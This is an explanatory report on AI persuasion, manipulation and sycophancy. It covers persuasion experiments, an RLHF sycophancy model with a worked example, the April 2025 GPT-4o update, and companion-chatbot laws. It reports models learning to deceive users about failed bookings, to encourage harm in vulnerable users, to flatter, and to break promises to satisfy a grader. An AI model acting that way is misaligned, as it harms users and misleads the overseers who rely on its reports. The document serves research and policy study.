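Another of the 2026 experiments, on charitable giving, had a similar result. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. On average, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had talked about something else, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Hackenburg and colleagues had told Claude to explain what a donation achieves, but participants rated it higher than the canvassers on every method of persuasion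 they were asked about, including arousing emotion. Feelings could therefore have played a part even in a conversation designed around facts, although the ratings may only reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

### Appeals to fear and guilt

The experiments so far tested persuasion in general, but Google DeepMind set out to measure manipulation, which it defined as influence that undermines a person's capacity to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or dietary supplements after talking to Gemini 3 Pro or reading a set of one-sided cards.

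The researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal in every conversation, such as steering the participant towards a riskier investment fund. They told one version to use manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and invented urgency. Another version was not given these techniques and was told not to deceive anyone.

In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of replies from the version with manipulative instructions contained at least one manipulative technique, compared with 8.8 per cent from the other version. Both versions changed participants' views more often than the cards did, but neither did so clearly more often than the other.

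Appeals to fear and guilt, the most obviously emotional techniques, were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour. Disparaging other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change in beliefs. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Gemini may have used fear when a participant was already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped a little.

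Gemini was most effective in the investment task, which came closest to Cowie's example of an unsuitable financial service. Participants who talked to either version were more likely than those who read the cards to switch to the fund it favoured and to stake bonus money on their choice. The version with manipulative instructions was better than the other on one measure, strengthening views that people already held. In the supplements task, the manipulative instructions made participants more likely to reverse their preference, while the version without them was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference. Emotional pressure may therefore work in some settings and not in others, though the instructions also covered techniques that have little to do with emotion.

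Machines can change people's opinions, as Cowie warned, but they do so mainly with information rather than emotion. Emotional appeals also get people to act, but they are not especially effective compared with other methods.

### How far people resist

None of these experiments found AI persuasion to be "almost irresistible". In the contests with debaters and laypeople, 48 per cent of the participants who began by opposing the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for human persuaders. The AI's figure is high for a conversation of about 14 minutes, but more than half of the opponents still did not switch to its side. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points out of 100.

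The effects also fade. A month after talking to GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments, participants retained roughly 40 per cent of the initial change. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the later contests, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. People who had talked to Claude about Save the Children were no longer clearly more generous after about four and a half months.

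Participants were not on their guard either. In the contests, the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and in the petition experiments, the models had instructions to hide their aim. Earlier research cited by Stock and colleagues found that people were harder to influence once they knew what a persuasive system was trying to do. Knowing only that a message came from an AI does not seem to have the same effect.

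The claim that people can hardly resist persuasion by a chatbot has therefore failed for single conversations. But even a shift of a few points could decide a close election if enough voters had such conversations. The participants in these experiments were paid for their time, however, and getting people to spend fifteen minutes discussing politics with a chatbot may be harder than changing their minds once they do.

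### A persuader people trust

The early writers worried more about a machine that people know well, and these experiments are much less informative about that case. The participants had no history with their persuader and no reason to want its approval. A companion app may have talked with its user every night for a year. It would have a record of the user's fears, and the user would feel obliged to return many favours if people reciprocate over months as Fogg and Nass's participants did over minutes.

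A relationship with the user may make an AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that text messages between friends can be unusually effective at getting people to vote, and they caution that AI's persuasive advantage over human strangers may not extend to persuaders whom people already trust. An AI companion could become such a persuader. Frequent conversations might also renew an effect that would otherwise fade, although people could just as easily tire of hearing the same argument.

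The exercise adviser Laura's warmth did not make people exercise more, which is a little evidence that warmth does not make an AI more persuasive. But she was urging people to do something they already wanted to do. Companion apps already use guilt and curiosity to delay users who say goodbye, though keeping someone in a conversation is easier than changing their vote or selling them a bad investment.

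The danger that a trusted companion could become almost irresistible is therefore untested. A direct test would have to let people become attached to a companion over months and then have it argue for something against their interests. Researchers could hardly do this ethically with real stakes. Akbulut and colleagues invented the investment funds and supplements in their much shorter study to avoid causing real harm. They named companionship and romance among the settings that still need study.

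## Designers' intentions and the effects of training on approval

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose what each model argued for. Most early writers likewise imagined manipulation starting with a person who wanted something and used a machine to get it. But a chatbot can also become manipulative without anyone intending it, because developers train it to give replies that people approve of. A company may not notice a manipulative habit that its model picked up in training, so the habit can be harder to remove than an instruction to manipulate.

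### The designer as the source

Reynolds and Picard expressed the early view when they wrote that computers lack free will, so they cannot choose between good and bad and "largely carry out their designer's choices". They cited interviews in which 75 per cent of computer science students said that computers make decisions, but only 21 per cent held a computer morally responsible for its errors. One student said the computer's decisions were ones that "somebody else made before".

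Reynolds and Picard also thought of a technology as a contract between its designer and its users. They suggested that if people feel comfortable with a program after trying it for a while, this may be a sign that the designer's ethical decisions match what users find acceptable.

Klein worried about "second-hand manipulation by humans", meaning that some people would use machines to manipulate others. The manufacturers and politicians in his examples all have a motive to do this. His program, CASPER, could not have developed a strategy of its own, because it followed a fixed script and did not learn from its users.

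Cowie asked which designer is to blame when a research team builds a basic system without intending to deceive anyone and someone else customises it to deceive. He thought the law and the public would probably hold the research team responsible unless it had taken "active steps to prevent foreseeable abuse". The question has become more pressing because a company can now build a companion character on a language model that another company trained.

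Reynolds and Picard, Klein and Cowie do not appear to have considered a machine that learns to manipulate people because those people reward it for doing so. They did consider some harms that nobody intends. Cowie gave the example of users who wrongly expect practical help from a caring face, but there the designer still chose the face. Picard feared a computer that acts on its own emotions, but that harm requires a machine with feelings.

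Cowie came closest to predicting this. He wrote that responsibility lies "firmly with the builder" as long as builders make systems that do only a few things and specify when to do each. A language model can do an enormous number of things, and nobody specifies when it should do most of them.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training.) They started from a standard rule for how training changes the share of each possible reply to a message:

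new share ∝ old share × exp(reward / β)

- The old share is how often the model gives a particular reply before training, and the new share is how often it does so afterwards.
- The reward is the score that the reply receives in training.
- β (beta) is a positive number that sets how firmly training holds the model to its old behaviour. The smaller it is, the more the reward counts.
- exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.
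- The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the new shares, calculate the right-hand side for every reply and divide each result by the total, so that the shares add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user describes a quarrel and the model has two possible replies. One validates the user, and 70 per cent of people approve of it. The other is candid about the user's part in the quarrel, and 55 per cent approve. The model starts by giving each reply half the time, the reward is the approval rate, and β is 0.05.

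For the validating reply, the right-hand side is 0.5 × exp(0.70 / 0.05), or 0.5 × exp(14), which is about 601,000. For the candid reply, it is 0.5 × exp(11), or about 29,900. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives 0.953, so the model now validates the user about 95 per cent of the time. It rarely gives the candid reply, even though most people approved of that reply too. Average approval has risen only from 62.5 to 69.3 per cent.

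The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Share of validating replies after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.15 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.02 | 99.9% |

The rule describes the best outcome for a developer who wants to maximise average reward minus a penalty for changing the model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new shares are from the old ones. In the example, the 95 per cent mixture scores 0.668 after the penalty, compared with 0.665 for always validating and 0.625 for leaving the model alone. Real training only approximates this outcome. Shapira and colleagues use the reciprocal of β, so 0.05 here corresponds to 20 in their paper.

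The effect also depends on how often the model validated the user before training. If it had done so only 1 per cent of the time, the same rewards would raise this to 17 per cent. If it had never done so, the share would stay at zero. Such training strengthens existing tendencies, and Shapira and colleagues point out that it hardly affects a model that is very likely to give the same answer whatever the user thinks.

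They also show that training can make candid replies less common even when people like them better on average. Suppose that 60 per cent of people approve of each candid reply. Nine in ten validating replies get 50 per cent approval, and the tenth is so charming that it gets 90, for an average of 54. If the two kinds start with equal shares, weak training (β = 0.5) lowers the share of validating replies slightly, to 48 per cent. Strong training (β = 0.05) raises it to 98 per cent, nearly all of them the charming ones. A developer who checked only average approval, or tested only weak training, would wrongly expect strong training to favour candid replies.

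Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that rewards favouring agreement were common and made models' behaviour drift. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. Developers have to know about the problem to do this, and it is easy to miss. According to *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for users' well-being, a model rewarded for affirming replies learns to treat comforting someone and agreeing with them as the same thing, and a rating does not record which of the two the person liked.

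### Simulated users who reward harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far this process could go with feedback from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which companies can collect for free. They began with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards the well-rated replies and away from the badly rated ones.

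| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking system had failed | Say that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after making the choice | Leave out the risks |
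| Politics | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

Before this training, the model behaved well in nearly all these conversations, except for some about risky choices. It learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family.

Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users rewarding such encouragement. The model received a short description of each user, which for this small group hinted that the person was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The exact hint did not matter, because the model still singled out the group when the descriptions did not call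 its members gullible.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. The model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored no differently from the original. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage people from travelling instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

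In some runs, the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply, but in these runs it showed few signs of ill will.

The researchers simulated the users and decided what those users would reward, so the experiment does not show how many real people would reward harmful advice. Williams and colleagues also acknowledged that the set-up for risky choices was unrealistic. However, their argument requires only that a small minority of users reward harmful advice, and they cite experiments from the same year by Wen and colleagues in which preference training led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct.

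Paid raters are harder to exploit individually than users of a chatbot with memory, because the model usually knows nothing about the raters. In this experiment, the model learned to look for vulnerable users because doing so earned better ratings, although nobody told it to. Early writers had feared that someone would read people's emotions to manipulate them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

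Five months after Williams and colleagues published their results, a milder version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published soon afterwards, one aim was to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive. The update also made the model markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the model went beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

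OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and liked. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the worked example's terms, the new signal probably widened the reward gap between validating and candid replies.

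Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. The launch process did not include a test for sycophancy or the company's ongoing research on emotional reliance on chatbots. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI trusted the favourable user trial over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

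The trial was a poor check for this fault because it measured whether users liked the model, and the new reward signal had trained the model to be liked. The same problem affects Reynolds and Picard's suggestion that users' comfort may show that a designer's choices are acceptable. If a developer trains a machine to make people comfortable, their comfort is much weaker evidence that it treats them well.

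OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company said it would test for sycophancy before launches and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a launch, even when trial users were happy.

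These accounts come from OpenAI itself and do not describe a test that removed only the new signal, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up ratings. Even so, the episode is good evidence that a chatbot can flatter people against its designers' stated wishes, because OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But people at OpenAI chose to add the signal and to launch despite the testers' doubts.

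### Pleasing an automated grader

Developers also train models with automated graders, which might run a program a model has written and check whether it passes a set of tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training teaches a model to satisfy the grader even when its developers want something else. This is usually hard to detect because a well-made grader rewards what the developers want, so a model behaves the same way whether it aims to satisfy the grader or the developers.

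The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, separated the two aims by inventing a disagreement between the grader and OpenAI's leadership. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of made-up documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished at any cost.

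Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed it to finish the job. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

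What the documents said about the grader affected the early version's behaviour only slightly but the late version's heavily. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task where the model had an incentive to falsify reports. On harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, the model increasingly chose the style the grader favoured as training continued. The trend towards the grader was clear on some programming tests and uncertain on others. When the documents instead described a disagreement between users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little during training.

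None of these tasks involved anyone's feelings, and the versions of o3 had not received the safety training that OpenAI gives its products. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model may respond to graders in programming tasks but behave differently in ordinary chat. Still, the late version usually broke its promise even though the documents it was given described OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty. If a companion app's grader rewarded long conversations, telling the model to let people leave might similarly not be enough.

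### What companies choose to reward

Companies decide what to measure and reward, and Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, has described its choice openly. Williams and colleagues cite its 2023 paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, in which Robert Irvine and colleagues trained a scoring model on signs from real conversations that users wanted to keep talking. The chatbot generated several candidate replies, and the scoring model rejected the weaker ones. In trials, conversations became up to 70 per cent longer, and user retention rose by more than 30 per cent.

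The company chose this engagement target deliberately, but nobody there had to write a manipulative line to pursue it. Such a target also does not reliably lead to every kind of manipulation. In the study of how companion apps respond to goodbyes, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that gave any.

The evidence on OpenAI is more mixed. In August 2025 the company said it did not judge ChatGPT's success by how much time people spent on it, but did pay attention to whether they came back. In November The New York Times reported that trial users had been more likely to return daily to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and that an internal memo had set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The memo shows a commercial reason to prefer whichever version brings people back, but it is not evidence of a decision to flatter them, because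 a company can also gain daily users by making its product more useful.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, found many users who believed that OpenAI had deliberately made the chatbot agreeable to keep them engaged. Others described sycophancy as a by-product of training. These views are evidence of distrust, but not of what caused the behaviour, because ordinary users cannot see how a company made its decisions.

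Lawsuits may produce better evidence, because courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight American state attorneys general announced coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many of their accusations resemble claims that Meta settled in August. No court has ruled on the allegations against OpenAI.

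### Weighing the two causes

For general assistants such as ChatGPT, the evidence suggests that sycophancy comes from training on approval more than from deliberate design. OpenAI's written policy discouraged sycophancy, and the mathematics shows how a modest preference among raters could produce it anyway. The warmth experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher is a mixed case because a developer who deliberately makes a chatbot friendlier may accidentally make it more sycophantic.

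Deliberate design is more plausible for companion apps because their developers write the characters and sell an ongoing relationship. But investigators cannot tell from the apps' manipulative replies to goodbyes whether a company asked for this behaviour, rewarded it in training or failed to remove it. They would need to see the characters' instructions and the reward signals used to train the model.

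Designers' intentions and the effects of training often work together. Someone at a company decides to reward approval or longer conversations, and training then produces replies that get them, including some that nobody at the company would have written. Klein's self-interested manufacturer could therefore manipulate its customers without intending to.

Not intending a harm is also a weaker excuse than it used to be. Cowie expected the law and the public to ask whether a team had tried to prevent foreseeable abuse, and the same test can apply to foreseeable side effects of training. Before 2024, a developer might reasonably have been surprised to find a model exploiting its most vulnerable users. After the experiments by Williams and colleagues and the GPT-4o update, a company that trains on users' approval has good reason to check for this before launching a model. Reynolds and Picard were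 right that designers make ethical choices on their users' behalf, and those choices now include what to reward in training and what to test for afterwards.

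## Which safeguards were proposed and which were adopted

The early writers addressed most of their proposed safeguards to designers, who could ignore them without penalty. American states did not begin to pass laws aimed specifically at companion chatbots until 2025. Parts of these laws closely resemble the old proposals, though the legislators may never have read them. A proposal can still count as adopted if companies now have to do what it recommended, or commonly do it anyway.

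### The rules in late 2026

The broadest document is IEEE 7014, a voluntary standard published in 2024 by the IEEE, an international association of engineers. It sets out ethical practices for designing and using systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotions.

The European Union's AI Act, also passed in 2024, is binding. Article 5 bans some manipulative uses of AI and bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Article 50 requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also requires anyone who uses emotion recognition on people to inform them.

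In the United States, the states have led in regulating chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* identifies 2025 as the first year in which several states introduced or passed bills explicitly about chatbots. New York's first such law, Article 47, took effect that November. It requires operators of AI companions to tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human, according to the National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions*. Operators must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

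The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), has a similar rule on suicide. It also requires operators to tell adults that the chatbot is not human, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for a human. Operators must always tell users they know to be minors, and must remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

New York's second law, Article 48, goes much further. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that chatbots may not offer to minors, including flattery and emotional appeals. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. China published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025 and final rules in April 2026.

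| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7014 | Available since 2024 | None (voluntary) |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | Fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since August 2026 | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| New York, Article 47 | In force since 5 November 2025 | Attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
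| California, SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force since 15 July 2026 | Government regulators |
| New York, Article 48 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation |

### The ethical contract

In 2004 Reynolds and Picard proposed an explicit ethical contract between designers and users. It would state which emotions a system senses and how, who can see the results, and what they may do with them. The idea came from contractualism, a moral theory which holds that people must be able to justify their principles to everyone affected. They thought users could judge a designer's choices sooner by reading a contract than by trying the product.

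They tested the idea with an online questionnaire. Of the 125 responses, 64 were complete and free of errors. These 64 participants each read four scenarios about a program that detected an emotion and used it to recommend music or news. In one, a camera and a pressure-sensitive mouse picked up a listener's excitement at a song. Thirty-one participants also received a contract with each scenario, and the other 33 did not.

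Participants rated how the system would affect their privacy, from 1 (completely invaded) to 7 (completely respected). The average rating was 3.4 among those with a contract and 2.6 among those without, so even people with a contract leaned towards feeling invaded. Those with a contract also reported slightly more comfort, but chance could explain that difference, and they were not significantly more willing to use the system.

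The privacy result is less certain than it looks. Each person gave four ratings, and the published statistics are consistent with a calculation that treated all 256 ratings as coming from different people. The contract group also read instructions to imagine using the system for a month and finding that it behaved "just as the contract dictates", which real users can seldom check. The higher ratings may therefore reflect that reassurance, or the contract's promise of anonymity, more than the existence of an agreement.

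Reynolds and Picard believed explicit contracts were already spreading. One of their examples was P3P, a technical standard that let a web browser read a site's privacy policy and accept or reject it for the user. It never caught on widely, and its issuer, the World Wide Web Consortium, declared it obsolete in 2018. Ordinary privacy policies are now common, but a company can write one without listing the emotions its product infers.

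Lawmakers have adopted parts of the contract for sensors. Greene describes a California privacy law, in effect since January 2020, that gives residents the right to know what kinds of data a business collects about them and how it uses that data. They can also demand that the business delete their biometric data, including images of the face, voice recordings and typing rhythms. The EU's rule on emotion recognition is even closer to what Reynolds and Picard wanted, because it requires notice of the sensing itself.

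The EU rule does not cover most of what chatbots do, so the ethical contract remains largely unadopted for conversational AI. The AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines confirm that this excludes the content of written text. A shop that uses a camera to detect sadness has to tell its customers, but the operator of a chatbot that infers grief from a typed message about a funeral does not have to tell its users.

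### Sensing under the user's control

In 2000 Picard wrote that emotion-sensing technology would succeed best if people applied it "only in the service of users' needs, under their control, and for their benefit". She presented this as a forecast, but her group built it into its prototypes as a rule. One prototype mouse measured how hard the user squeezed it, but only while pointing at a feedback icon. A wearable music player could detect how calm or energetic its owner was, but it would not try to cheer the owner up unless told to.

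The group also wrote the rule into its own policy, which binds only the MIT Media Lab. The lab pledges to protect users with measures such as encryption, separating people's identities from data about their emotions, and analysing signals as they arrive without storing sensitive information.

Another of the group's devices shows a weakness in relying on control alone. Picard's colleague Matt Norwood attached thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the laboratory's coffee machine, which recorded which of its 31 operating states had pleased or annoyed customers. Customers could press either button whenever they liked, so they had complete control over what they communicated. ChatGPT's users have the same two buttons, and OpenAI's training on their ratings probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Those users controlled the ratings they gave but not how OpenAI used them, so the arrangement met only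 one of Picard's three conditions.

Companies have adopted the rule in part. ChatGPT users can delete conversations and turn off its memory. OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports a statement in which OpenAI listed parental controls and break reminders among its existing protections. But when Meta began using conversations with its assistant for advertising, users could opt out only by not using the assistant.

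New York's Article 48 relies on prohibition rather than choice. From January, a chatbot may not ask minors unprompted questions about their emotions, which would seem to rule out the "hey, how's it going?" that Picard once suggested. It also may not use what they told it about their health, well-being or personal matters in an earlier session, or more than twelve hours before. This could break the cycle that Steeves and Kerr described, in which a program uses what people confide to seem more like a friend, which leads them to confide more.

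The prohibition would stop a tutoring chatbot from remembering that a pupil panics before exams, even if the pupil wanted it to remember. The EU's ban has a similar effect on systems that use sensors. Picard's "Learning Companion", which monitored students for signs of frustration, would probably be illegal in a European school if it used a camera, although a text chatbot could look for the same frustration in what students typed.

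### Rules for persuaders

In their 1999 guidelines, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander proposed what they called a golden rule of persuasion. As Cowie quotes it, designers should never try to persuade anyone of something "they themselves would not consent to be persuaded of". Under this rule, for example, designers who would not want to be talked into an unsuitable pension should not build a machine that sells one.

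The golden rule is easy to remember, but it depends on designers wanting what their users want. Cowie pointed out that golden rules are famously bad guides for judges and masochists, and suggested adding people who love programming to the list. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's version also covers what people are persuaded of, not how they are persuaded, so a designer who would be glad to exercise more could approve of a machine that makes people feel guilty until they exercise.

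Baumann and Döring focused on the user rather than the designer. They argued that anyone who learns about another person's emotions must respect that person's control over the information and must not use it to exploit the person's vulnerabilities. From these duties they derived their rule that systems should do nothing their users "do not or cannot endorse". Cowie's own list of obligations combines the two approaches, holding that builders should not make systems that treat people in ways the builders would resent or fully informed users would reject.

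No major law contains either rule in full. The nearest is the EU's ban on manipulation, which applies only when several conditions hold together:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision.
- The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

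The impairment condition is close to Baumann and Döring's concern with autonomy, but the harm condition excludes many cases. Few users would endorse a companion app making them feel guilty about saying goodbye, yet a few extra minutes of conversation would rarely count as significant harm. Europe's ban therefore probably does not cover one of the clearest known cases of emotional manipulation by chatbots.

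The ban also goes beyond what most early writers had in mind. It covers systems that have the effect of distorting people's behaviour, as well as those whose makers intend it. The Commission's guidelines mention that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they earn good ratings in preference training. A company could therefore break the law without planning to manipulate anyone.

China's draft rules required companion services to give users a convenient way to leave and forbade them to obstruct anyone who tried. They also barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or creating dependence. These provisions are closer to Baumann and Döring's rule than anything in the AI Act, but they rely on officials rather than users to decide which influences are acceptable.

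California's SB 243 has no rule against emotional manipulation. An early version would have restricted unpredictable rewards used to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill. New York's Article 48 bars "emotional appeals" to minors without requiring proof of harm. For adults in both states, the rules proposed in 1999 and 2011 are still only advisory.

### The illusion of emotion

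An early safeguard came from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body that funds university research. It backed five principles for robotics, which Cowie lists in his chapter. The fourth is that "the illusion of emotions and intent" should not be used to exploit vulnerable users. Cowie thought anyone who accepted the principles for robots could hardly deny that they should apply to virtual characters too. The principles were not binding, but he believed they gave official standing to a widespread concern, and he warned his colleagues not to ignore them.

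The principle permits the illusion. Bickmore's exercise adviser Laura would have complied, because she expressed sympathy to encourage people to exercise, but a character that used the same sympathy to sell a lonely pensioner a subscription would have violated it.

Article 5 of the AI Act makes part of this principle law by banning systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. The list omits loneliness and grief, which a companion app could easily exploit, so a bereaved man of fifty with a good income might well not be covered.

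New York has gone further for minors by banning the false impression itself as well as its exploitation. Under Article 48, a chatbot may not suggest to minors that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, even as a fictional character. It also may not claim a personal or professional relationship with them or encourage them to keep their conversations secret. When courts judge whether a chatbot deceives minors, they must have "credulous and unthinking minors" in mind. Cowie had expected false impressions of caring to do most harm to users without full adult judgement, the group this standard is meant to protect.

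The law covers almost any chatbot that holds an open-ended conversation, so it applies to general assistants as well as companion apps. Operators must also withhold the banned features from everyone in New York until they have checked that a user is not a minor, so adults who want a chatbot that claims to love them will first have to go through an age check.

Once they pass that check, much of the protection New York gives them against the illusion is a notice every three hours, and the evidence that such notices work is weak. Sparrow originally worried about lonely old people, but the US lawmakers who have done most to restrict simulated feelings have concentrated on minors.

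### Testing first and admitting limits

Klein thought it "imperative, scientifically as well as ethically" to explore the effects of comforting machines as fully as possible before they came into widespread use. He listed questions for this research, from how such machines would change the way people treat one another to whether governments might use them to keep citizens docile. He also agreed that machines should show users what they can and cannot do, and he thought some systems that simulate human behaviour should not be built at all.

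Cowie similarly called for "certifying competence", meaning that builders should find out what their systems can and cannot do and tell the public plainly. He admitted that this is extremely hard, because the effects depend on human psychology, which nobody fully understands. People who have put years of work into a product are also reluctant to announce its faults. He gave the lie detector as a warning, since it was widely believed to work but was much more likely to stigmatise innocent people than to identify guilty ones.

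Klein's demand for study before widespread use was not adopted in its original form. Companies released chatbots to hundreds of millions of people before the month-long trials of their emotional effects took place.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires chatbot developers to publish a child-safety risk assessment every year and submit their products to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Developers must also show how they tried to eliminate the risks, Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. This is the closest American law has come to Klein's demand, but it concerns only children, and many of the products are already in wide use.

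The timing in China's draft was closer to what Klein proposed. The draft would have required a security assessment when a provider launched a human-like service, and another when the service passed a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. But a security assessment may cover forbidden political content as well as emotional harm, so it is not quite the research Klein wanted.

SB 243 will produce some public data. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The figures will be hard to interpret, since a rise in referrals could mean more distress among users or better detection. The law limits the reports to these items, so they will not show whether anyone who received a referral got help.

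As for admitting limits, California's SB 243 requires operators to warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, and to publish details of their suicide protocol on their websites. These disclosures do a little to address Cowie's worry that users will mistakenly expect practical help from a machine that seems to care. But someone in a crisis is unlikely to look up a protocol on a website, and SB 243 does not require the chatbot to explain during the conversation what it cannot do.

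American lawmakers have also exempted customer service, where Klein feared "computational Prozac" for angry customers. SB 243 does not cover chatbots used only for customer service. New York's Article 48 also exempts them, but only if they cannot discuss anything else.

### Three laws proposed in 2010

Most of the early proposals relied on designers' consciences. An exception is *Affective Computing: Invasive Technology and Legal Considerations to Protect Consumers* (2010), in which Lee Jonathan Steen and Philip Kim proposed three American laws. They based the laws on a discussion with 18 people. Only six had any idea beforehand what affective computing was, and most of the 18 had first assumed that the phrase was "effective computing".

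One of their examples was a car salesman whose glasses read customers' expressions and tell him which features of a car please them. When the customer did not know about the glasses, only three of the 18 thought this was fair. If a hidden human observer did the same job, 13 accepted it. If the salesman told the customer about the glasses, 15 accepted it, but almost all of them said they would probably avoid that dealer.

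Eighteen people at a conference session cannot represent the public, but their answers suggest that both the secrecy and the use of a machine bothered them. Steen and Kim designed their laws accordingly.

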